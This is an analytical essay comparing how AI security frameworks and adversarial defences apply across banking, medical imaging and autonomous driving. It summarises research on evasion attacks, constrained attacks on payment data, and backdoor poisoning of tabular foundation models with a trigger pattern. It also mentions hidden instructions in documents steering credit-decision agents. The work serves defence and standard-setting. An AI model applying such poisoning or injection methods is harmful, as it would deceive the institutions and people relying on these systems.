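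Many of the objectives have little to do with finance. GV-1.1.1 would suit a hospital without change. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026) summarises ten objectives, including a policy on acceptable use of AI, checks on suppliers and a procedure for tracking people's consent. Almost any large company could adopt these. Braswell picked objectives that lawyers can help with, so the more technical ones may be more specific to finance.

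The clearest adaptation to finance concerns law and evidence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* links the requirements on bias testing and monitoring to US laws on credit discrimination, credit reports and unfair practices. It also points out that bank examiners already work with spreadsheets of controls, owners and evidence, the format in which the framework presents its objectives. The law firm expects examiners to adopt the framework as a template. This is plausible, although the framework is voluntary and a firm that advises banks has an interest in saying so.

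The framework covers AI risk in general, and "secure and resilient" is only one of the principles it takes from NIST. KPMG, which contributed to it, stresses that it is not an exhaustive catalogue of risks or controls. A bank would therefore still have to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for a more robust fraud model. The U.S. Department of the Treasury presents avoiding prescriptive requirements as an advantage, which it is for a small bank with simple systems. But the framework, like the general standards, does not establish how secure a bank's model needs to be.

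### Is there a health-sector counterpart?

Unlike finance, health care appears to have no single government-backed framework that turns NIST's AI framework into control objectives for the whole sector, but it does have parts of one. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's glossary serves the same purpose as the AI Lexicon, the list of definitions that the Treasury released with the finance framework. The report CR515 covers threat models for machine learning devices, and MITRE's rubric adapts a general risk score.

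*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a study of AI agents by Maiti. The study links six groups of threats to particular provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule, using a working healthcare system with nine agents. A hospital could combine all these documents, but it would have to reconcile their terms and ratings itself.

One likely reason for the difference is that bank supervisors examine the whole institution, while the FDA reviews individual devices. A list of duties for an organisation therefore suits bank supervision well. In health care, the manufacturer controls the model and the hospital controls the archive, so a single list would have to divide responsibility for each security measure between them.

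### Precedents from safety engineering

Engineers have adapted general standards to industries for decades. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission completed in 2000, covers electronic systems that keep people safe, such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Standards committees later derived versions for process plants, machinery, railways and, in 2011, cars (ISO 26262).

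Both standards require engineers to decide how dependable a safety function has to be, but they handle the decision differently.

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| Choosing a level | Engineers pick a suitable method, and annexes give examples | Engineers must use one fixed table |
| People's ability to avoid harm | A factor in one of the example methods | A compulsory factor |
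| Target for dangerous hardware failures at the strictest level | Between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour | Below one in 100 million per hour |

The fixed table in ISO 26262 follows a simple sum:

$$n = S + E + C, \qquad n = 10 \to \text{D}, \quad 9 \to \text{C}, \quad 8 \to \text{B}, \quad 7 \to \text{A}$$

*S* is the severity of the harm, from 1 to 3. *E* is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from 1 to 4. *C* is how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

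A fault that makes a car steer slightly out of its lane on a motorway could be fatal (3), and cars drive on motorways often (4). If at least nine in ten drivers could correct the steering in time, *C* is 2 and the total is 9, so level C applies. In a driverless car, no driver can correct the steering, so *C* rises to 3 and the same fault requires level D.

IEC 61508 could not prescribe this table because it also covers systems without drivers, such as chemical plants. The version for cars makes the decision easier to check, since carmakers who disagree must compare the same three numbers. However, a sector's assumptions can become outdated. The factor *C* made most sense when every car had a driver, and its role changes in cars without one.

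The health-software standard IEC 81001-5-1 adapts another sector's standard, IEC 62443-4-1, which was published in 2018 and covers secure product development for industrial automation. This suggests that secure development is much the same for a factory controller and for software that reads medical scans.

IEC 81001-5-1, the health software version of IEC 62443-4-1, mainly changes how a manufacturer judges a threat. IEC 62443-4-1 requires a threat model for each product that rates the severity of each threat with a scoring system such as CVSS. IEC 81001-5-1 keeps the threat analysis but connects it to the manufacturer's risk management for patient safety. A weakness with a modest technical score can therefore rank high if it could delay an urgent diagnosis. IEC 81001-5-1 also follows the usual life cycle of medical software and has an annex for products developed before the standard existed.

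Neither standard was written with machine learning in mind. A manufacturer could add evasion and poisoning attacks to its threat model and use the connection to patient safety to help rank them, but it would have to find suitable tests elsewhere. An adapted standard usually has the same gaps as the general standard it is based on.

### The costs of many versions

Duplicated audits are the most obvious cost. Suppose a company sells an image model to *k* sectors. Each sector has *g* requirements in common with the others and *s* of its own. If every sector audits everything, the company faces the first number of checks. If assessors accept each other's results for the common part, it faces the second:

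$$N_{\text{separate}} = k\,(g+s), \qquad N_{\text{shared}} = g + k\,s$$

A company working in three sectors, each with the same 80 common requirements and 20 specific ones, would have 300 checks if each sector were assessed separately and 140 if the common requirements were checked only once. A common parent standard makes this saving possible, but only if the assessors trust each other's work. The Cyber Risk Institute makes a similar argument for its framework, which it has mapped to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework so that banks can extend their existing assessments instead of building a separate set of controls for AI.

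Even one sector can accumulate many versions. The table shows the guidance on AI or models that US financial firms could have consulted by the end of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Financial firms of all sizes |
| 17 April | Model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Banks, for models other than generative and agentic AI |
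| 10 September | New York guidance on cyber risk assessments | Firms under the state's cybersecurity rules |
| 16 September | AI framework of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors | State examiners |
| 15 October | Sound practices of the Financial Stability Board, an international body | Financial institutions worldwide |
| 4 November | OCC framework for AI | Examiners of national banks |

None of these creates new binding duties, and they overlap considerably. Both September documents cover governance, suppliers and regular reassessment, according to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*. A bank can reuse much of its evidence once someone has compared the texts. Each state decides whether to use the supervisors' framework. The OCC organises its own framework under six headings with 16 components, National Law Review reports. These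 do not correspond to NIST's four functions.

Differences in terminology add to the work of adapting standards. Inconsistent vocabulary had confused banks before the Treasury published its lexicon, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A glossary solves this problem within its own sector, but not for a company that sells to both banks and hospitals if each sector defines terms differently.

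Terms can also change within months. In July 2026 the Financial Stability Board advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but it had dropped the idea by October (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its overlay project but did not update older documents, so its pages now use two names for the same systems.

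Slow updates matter most for security, because attackers can develop new methods while a standard is being updated. ISO 26262 appeared 11 years after IEC 61508 was complete. The health version of IEC 62443-4-1 came almost four years after the original, and the finance version of NIST's AI framework came three years after. These gaps include time before each industry decided it needed its own version, so they overstate how long the writing takes. Still, each revision of a general standard can create more work for everyone who adapted it.

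A sector's version of a standard can also become outdated when a related rule changes. The finance framework cites SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that regulators replaced eight weeks after the framework came out.

Guda and colleagues saw a small-scale case of the same problem. Their AI agents checked the identity of people applying for consumer credit. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents couldn't use the new policy until a person approved it. This approval step protected them from false policies, but it also meant they kept requiring the extra check in the meantime. An internal audit found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

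These drawbacks are justified when a sector version changes what people do. The table in ISO 26262 does this because it can move a fault from one level to another, and so does a link between a software weakness and a delayed diagnosis. A control objective that only restates a general duty for the sector does not, although it may still help a bank organise its files. Committees could reduce delays by keeping details that change quickly, such as lists of attacks and test settings, in a separate annex. NIST plans to publish the finished overlays as data in an online tool, which should make this easier.

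### Shared threats and different legal weight

Guda and colleagues expect threat categories to be largely the same across sectors, but they expect the legal weight of each threat and the acceptable cost of controls to differ. They also conjecture that two controls are hard to implement and useful across sectors: records that let an auditor reconstruct each action, and least privilege, which means giving people and software only the access they need.

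Least privilege is an example of what they mean by legal weight. NIST's January outline includes it as a general control and suggests giving training software and monitoring agents their own identities with limited access. In most companies, excessive access is a weakness that matters if someone exploits it. In the credit system, the agents at first used accounts with far broader rights than any single case required. Reviewers found no job that justified those rights, and that alone counted as a failed control, although nobody had misused the accounts.

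Records are especially important for US lenders because they must explain refusals accurately. If hidden instructions in a document change an agent's decision, the refusal letter may give false reasons, which would break the law even if the attacker gained nothing. Being able to trace the decision therefore matters as much as preventing the attack. Adding this ability late was expensive because the engineers had to change and retest every tool so that it passed on a case number.

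This explanation is untested, but it is attractive because standards bodies could use it to decide what to share between sectors and what to adapt. Guda and colleagues studied one deployment in one sector and left the comparison between sectors to future work. Maiti's study of healthcare agents is a second case, but nobody seems to have checked whether the threats in the two studies match.

Their own list also raises a doubt about the conjecture. It has six categories: prompt injection, identity and authorisation, auditability, tool abuse, data residency and policy enforcement at system boundaries. They note that security researchers usually treat auditability as a defence and largely leave out data residency, meaning the country or environment where a company processes its data. Both are on the list mainly because regulation made them important. If law can add a category and not just make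 an existing one more serious, threats and legal weight are harder to separate than the conjecture suggests.

The conjecture also concerns agents built on language models. For models that process scans, payments or street scenes, the category name "evasion" is shared, but the attacker may edit a file, choose a different purchase or print a sticker. A proper test would give the same list of threats to separate teams at a hospital, a bank and a carmaker, and count the realistic attacks that fit none of the categories. The teams would also have to record how often two attacks in the same category needed different controls, because a shared name does little to help an engineer build the defence.

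## The same defences compared across the three domains

A hospital, a bank and a carmaker could all list the same six controls, but how well each control works depends on how inputs reach the model, how long a decision can wait and the consequences of a false alarm.

| Control | Medical imaging | Fraud detection | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lowers accuracy for every patient, especially with few scans to train on | Helps if the examples obey the rules of real payments, but more false alarms can cost more than the fraud | Helps against the changes used in training, so it needs stickers seen from many distances |
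| Input validation | A signature can prove that a scan came from a known machine | Rules can reject impossible records | Signs carry no signature, so the car has to compare its sensors |
| Limits on queries and outputs | Easy to set, because customers have accounts | The bank can block a card, but cannot hide a refusal | Nearly useless at the roadside |
| Human review | A radiologist can read the same scan | Analysts see only a few doubtful payments | Nobody can check each decision |
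| Rapid retraining | May need a regulator's permission | Possible at any time, but complaints arrive late | One update reaches the whole fleet, after new safety tests |
| Safe response | Refer the scan to a radiologist | Hold the payment or ask for a code | Slow down or stop, which can itself be dangerous |

### Safe responses, query limits and retraining

The safe response differs most between the fields. A system that suspects an attack must weigh the harm it could prevent against the cost of disturbing a genuine user. If the response fully prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above

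$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{C+H}$$

where *C* is the cost of responding to a genuine input and *H* the harm from ignoring an attack. Suppose, as before, that asking a customer for a code costs a bank 20 cents and an average fraud costs €129. The bank should then ask whenever the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.15%. Refusing the payment costs €2, so the bank should be at least 1.5% sure.

For a scan, *C* is a few minutes of a radiologist's time and *H* may be a missed tumour, so the hospital should refer even slightly suspicious scans. Staff time limits how many it can refer. With a false alarm rate of 3%, a hospital that takes 500 scans a day would refer about 15 genuine ones a day.

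Any response a car makes to a suspected attack can be dangerous in some situations. If a needless emergency stop on a motorway does a tenth as much harm on average as ignoring a real attack, the car should stop only when the probability of an attack exceeds 9%. In an empty car park, where a needless stop does little harm, the threshold would be close to zero. A carmaker therefore needs thresholds that change with the surroundings, and milder responses such as slowing down.

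Attackers can also trigger the safe response on purpose. Protesters did this by putting cones on robotaxis, and someone could delay a radiology department by sending it hundreds of suspicious scans. The risk is lower for a bank, because a thief gains nothing from a held payment.

Query limits differ almost as much. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared published attacks with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, only two described attacks that needed fewer than 100 queries, and eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000. A cap of 100 would therefore stop most of these attacks, but not an attacker who designs the input on a substitute model.

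A company that sells a scan reader can cap the number of queries from each account and return only a finding, without a confidence score. A bank in effect has a lower cap already, since a thief may lose use of a stolen card after two or three refused transactions. A carmaker cannot cap attempts to fool the camera, because any owner can test altered signs in private. Wang and colleagues drove past such signs 90 times in their test of four commercial cars.

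Retraining quickly helps only if the new version keeps its defences. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured how long this takes for a detector of malicious Windows programs. The detector needs monthly updates because 27% to 50% of the malware families in a given month had not appeared the month before. An ordinary update took about 14 minutes on one graphics card. Adding altered versions of the newest malware increased the time to 46 minutes and reduced the attack's success rate from 13% to about 5%.

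Altering the older training files as well took more than 18 hours and reduced the attack's success only to about 3%, while detection of unaltered malware fell by 32% to 44%. More adversarial training is therefore not always better, even for a team that has time for it. A bank that updates its model every week could easily spare the extra half hour. For a device manufacturer or a carmaker, the computing time matters little compared with the tests and approvals that may follow.

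### What a budget of 0.03 means in each field

Researchers usually scale inputs to between 0 and 1 before they set a perturbation budget. Multiplying the budget by the original range converts it to the original units. The table shows the results for 0.03, the FGSM budget in the SecMLOps experiment.

| Input | Original range | Largest change | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel in an 8-bit photograph | 0 to 255 | About 8 grey levels | Hard to notice |
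| Point in a CT scan | 4,096 values | About 123 units | 31% of a 400-unit display window |
| Payment amount | €0 to €10,000 | €300 | More than twice the average fraud of €129 |
| Card brand | 0 or 1 | 0.03 | No valid change |

CT units measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Water is at 0 and fat at about −100, so a change of 123 units is larger than the difference between them. A screen cannot show thousands of shades clearly, so radiologists choose a window of values, often about 400 units wide for soft tissue, and spread it from black to white. In that window, a change of 123 units amounts to about 78 of the screen's 256 grey levels, so a radiologist would probably see the noise at once.

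The figure also depends on how the developers prepare the scan. If they clip its values to the 400-unit window before scaling, a budget of 0.03 allows only 12 units, a tenth as much. Two manufacturers could both report that their scan readers withstand attacks at 0.03 after running very different tests. A medical standard should state the budget in CT units.

For payments, the same budget is too large for small amounts and too small for large ones. It could turn a €40 purchase into one of €340 but would hardly affect a €9,000 payment. As in *FraudBench*, it can never change the card brand.

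AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, calculates its limit from the data instead. It allows a distance of 2 for each category field, because switching from one category to another changes two columns, and adds the typical size of each numerical field:

$$\text{limit} = 2C + \sum_{j}\big|\text{median}(X_j)\big|$$

Here *C* is the number of category fields and *X<sub>j</sub>* contains the values of numerical field *j* in the genuine records. An altered record that exceeds this limit counts for less in the final score. The formula adapts to each dataset without an expert, but it does not account for what an attacker can do. A record in which every category has changed can stay within the limit, even if no attacker could change them all.

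### General methods with constraints from each field

An attacker usually cannot edit the numbers that a model receives, only the real object behind them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, built a general theory on this difference. They call the numbers the feature space and the real objects, such as programs or payments, the problem space. In simplified form, an attacker in the problem space solves

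$$\min_{T}\; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma$$

Here *z* is the original object, *T* is a series of real changes to it, and φ is the software that turns the object into numbers. The function *f<sub>t</sub>* is negative when the model gives the answer *t* that the attacker wants. The last part requires the altered object to satisfy a set of constraints, Γ. Pierazzi and colleagues sort these constraints into four kinds and leave each field to specify them. The table gives invented examples.

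| Constraint | Altered scan | Fraudulent payment | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Edit any pixel in the stored file | Choose the amount, shop, time and device | Add stickers, paint or light |
| Preserved meaning | The scan still shows the same disease | The thief still gets something worth selling | People still read it as a stop sign |
| Plausibility | A radiologist sees an ordinary scan | An analyst sees an ordinary purchase | Passers-by see graffiti or wear |
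| Survival of preprocessing | The change survives compression and resizing | The payment passes the bank's fixed rules | The change survives the camera's image processing |

An attack that works in theory can fail in practice because real changes to a transaction have side effects. A thief who splits a €600 purchase into two payments of €300 lowers the amount, as intended, but also raises the number of payments in the past hour, which may make the model more likely to flag the fraud.

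Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack is possible only if some change to the model's numerical input, within the field's constraints, would fool the model. If such a change exists, a real attack is possible as long as the attacker can turn every allowed change into a real object.

Someone who edits an image file meets that second condition because they can set each pixel separately. An intruder in a hospital's archive can do this, but a vandal with a sticker has less control because which pixels change depends on light, distance and the camera. Laboratory attacks on images are therefore better evidence about hospital archives than about roads, even though both fields use image models.

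Each field can use the theory to decide what to specify, but someone still has to build the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues did so for Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, and each took only a few minutes to make on average. The transplanting software would not work for payments or road signs.

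*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) made more of the work reusable. Users only write the domain's rules in a simple formal language, and the software turns each rule into a penalty. The penalty is zero if a record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it. In the earlier loan example, cutting the loan to $9,000 but keeping the old instalment of $332.14 gives a penalty of 33.21, the difference between the old instalment and the correct one.

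Their main attack, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary search that starts from copies of a genuine record. It keeps the versions that do best on three measures: the model's suspicion score, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. The table gives its success rates against random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Data | Rules linking features | Success, no defence | Success after adversarial retraining |
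|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10 | 41.5% | 3.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Malware | 7 | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 31.9% | 22.1% |

Retraining on the attack's own examples (adversarial retraining) nearly stopped the attack for loans but made almost no difference for malware. With neural networks, however, it cut the attack's success rate only from 97.5% to 85.2% for loans, but from 100% to 0.8% for botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers). The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the field, so a sector standard that required only adversarial retraining would protect some banks far better than others.

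Writing the rules takes expertise that a testing team may lack. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) describes software that learns the rules from data. It starts with every possible rule and deletes any that a genuine record breaks. In tests on network traffic and phishing, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules, and enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

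Very strict rules amount to memorising the training data, so the method rejects new but genuine records, while looser rules let more attacks through. A bank with very strict rules would reject genuine transactions whenever honest customers started to shop in a new way. The method would do little for scans or street photographs, which have few such rules.

### Does robustness to one change protect against another?

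*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that, in a simple artificial task, resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. This gave an early reason to doubt that a model that resists pixel noise would also resist stickers and altered payments, so one general test may not be enough.

In their task, a model can rely on one strong clue or on thousands of weak ones. Relying on the strong clue protects it against a tiny change to every input value, which hardly affects that clue but reverses all the weak ones together. Relying on the weak clues protects it against a large change to a single value, which reverses only the strong clue. No model's average accuracy over the two attacks can be better than guessing.

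Results on real images are less extreme. When Tramèr and Boneh trained models on several kinds of change at once, the models usually made 5% to 10% more errors than models trained for a single kind. The worst result was on handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in the field, where accuracy under attack was only about 50%.

More recent evidence comes from the malware detector. Because it turns each program file into an image, Li and colleagues could attack the same model in two ways. PGD changes the image, and the result need not correspond to any working program. MalGuise rewrites parts of the file so that the program still runs.

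Training a detector against PGD or rewritten files gave no reliable protection against the other attack. Detectors trained on rewritten files and the undefended detector both failed against PGD every time. Most detectors trained on PGD did no better against rewritten files than the undefended detector, except at the setting with the fewest false alarms. A carmaker or hospital that tests only with pixel noise should expect a similar gap for stickers and generated images, although nobody has shown that it would be as large.

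Protection also depended on the size of the attack. A detector trained with a budget of 2/255 let through 70% of the attacks at 8/255, compared with 9% for one trained at 8/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the same weakness for ordinary photographs and proposes a model that adjusts to different budgets. That could make the choice of training budget less critical, but the model still has to be trained on the right kind of change.

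One exception is *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), which examines whether unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate can protect a model against realistic attacks.

| Task | Cheap examples used in training | Protection against realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | PGD without any rules | Complete |
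| Text classification | Words with a wrong letter | Partial |
| Malware detection | Changes to the features alone | Little or none |

Training on examples that take little compute to generate raised a botnet detection model's accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset. For film reviews, the same method raised accuracy from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on realistic examples raised it to 17.7%. Generating four times as many of the low-compute examples did not close the gap.

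Dyrmishi and colleagues found a likely explanation in how the attacks changed the records. In the botnet data, PGD and the realistic attacks moved records in nearly the same direction, but in the malware data they moved them in different directions and by very different amounts. An engineer could quickly check whether a small set of realistic attacks moves records in the same direction as PGD. If it does, training on PGD examples may be enough.

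The check could save a lot of money, because the realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long to generate. A bank could run it on a few hundred altered payments. A carmaker would first have to print and photograph stickers, so it would save less.

### What practitioners report

So far, surveys of people who build these systems show little about which attacks each sector faces. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Even this is uncertain with so few people. Of the six links tested, only the one for a background in privacy would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

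The survey by Grosse and colleagues is much larger but still too small to compare sectors. About 42 of the 271 participants worked in healthcare, 25 in the car industry and 13 in finance and insurance. It does indicate how much access outsiders have, as only 4.1% of participants described a system open to white-box evasion and 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. Query limits tended to be at the extremes, with more than a third of participants allowing no queries and about 16% allowing an unlimited number.

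These figures suggest that many white-box tests assume too much access. A bank choosing between two defences would learn more from a test limited to a few dozen queries.

An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that they considered poisoning more relevant than evasion, backdoors, model theft or membership inference. It found no organisational characteristic that predicted exposure to threats, but organisations that had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target had more defences. On that basis, banks, which see fraud every day, would have more defences than hospitals, which may never have noticed an attack on a model.

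*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups. Three worked for the same healthcare company, and none described their field as banking or cars. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. They also thought about whole workflows instead of single models, which is closer to how the controls compared here work. The researchers also found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems, which fits the view that payments has the most active attackers.

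For driving, 15 vehicle-security experts checked the diagrams in *SoK* of how an attack spreads from a sensor through the rest of the car. At least 90% rated the diagrams correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the diagrams handled uncertainty. The experts were judging a method, so their answers do not show how often carmakers face such attacks. A survey that asked a few hundred people in each sector the same questions would be more useful than any of these studies for deciding what a sector standard should cover.

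### Shared foundation models

The case for separate frameworks could weaken if all three fields come to adapt the same foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants already took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. A hospital and a carmaker might start from the same image model and inherit the same backdoor. An attacker could also download that model and use it to design adversarial examples.

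How far such attacks spread depends on how similar the models remain. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested attacks designed for one image model on eight others and found that they worked much better on models of the same type than on models with a different architecture. Even when two systems share a few parts, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer only if the components meant to make them robust reacted to changes in a similar way.

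Hardening a shared model could help attackers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image models and found that attacks crafted on the adversarially trained ones transferred better to other models. A supplier that publishes a robust foundation model may therefore protect its direct users but help attackers craft better attacks on other models.

Banks are less likely to share an image model with a hospital, but foundation models for tables also exist, including the two that did badly under attack on Lending Club loans. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison the labelled examples these models consult. The researchers added an artificial pattern and the label "harmless" to 10 of 2,000 examples of network traffic. One model then classified 96% of the malicious traffic with that pattern as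 harmless, and another classified nearly 100% as harmless.

This closely resembles the false cases that Zuo and colleagues added to a library of medical scans, so hospitals and banks could use much the same controls, such as restricting who can add examples. The similarity is the best evidence that new kinds of models are making the fields' weaknesses more alike.

Each domain's own rules still matter. The pattern set some features ten standard deviations from the average, and a bank that knows the normal range of each data field could reject such records. Accuracy did not fall consistently when the attacker could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled examples, even if the attacker chose a fifth of them.

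Shared models do not change how an attack reaches the system or what happens afterwards. The thief still has to make a profitable purchase, and the vandal's sticker still has to work in the rain. The argument from foundation models is therefore strong for supplier controls, such as checking a model's origin and searching it for backdoors, but weak for evasion tests and safe responses. A supplier could run the backdoor tests once for customers in all three fields, but each customer would still need to repeat some of them after adapting the model, because the new training data could introduce another backdoor.
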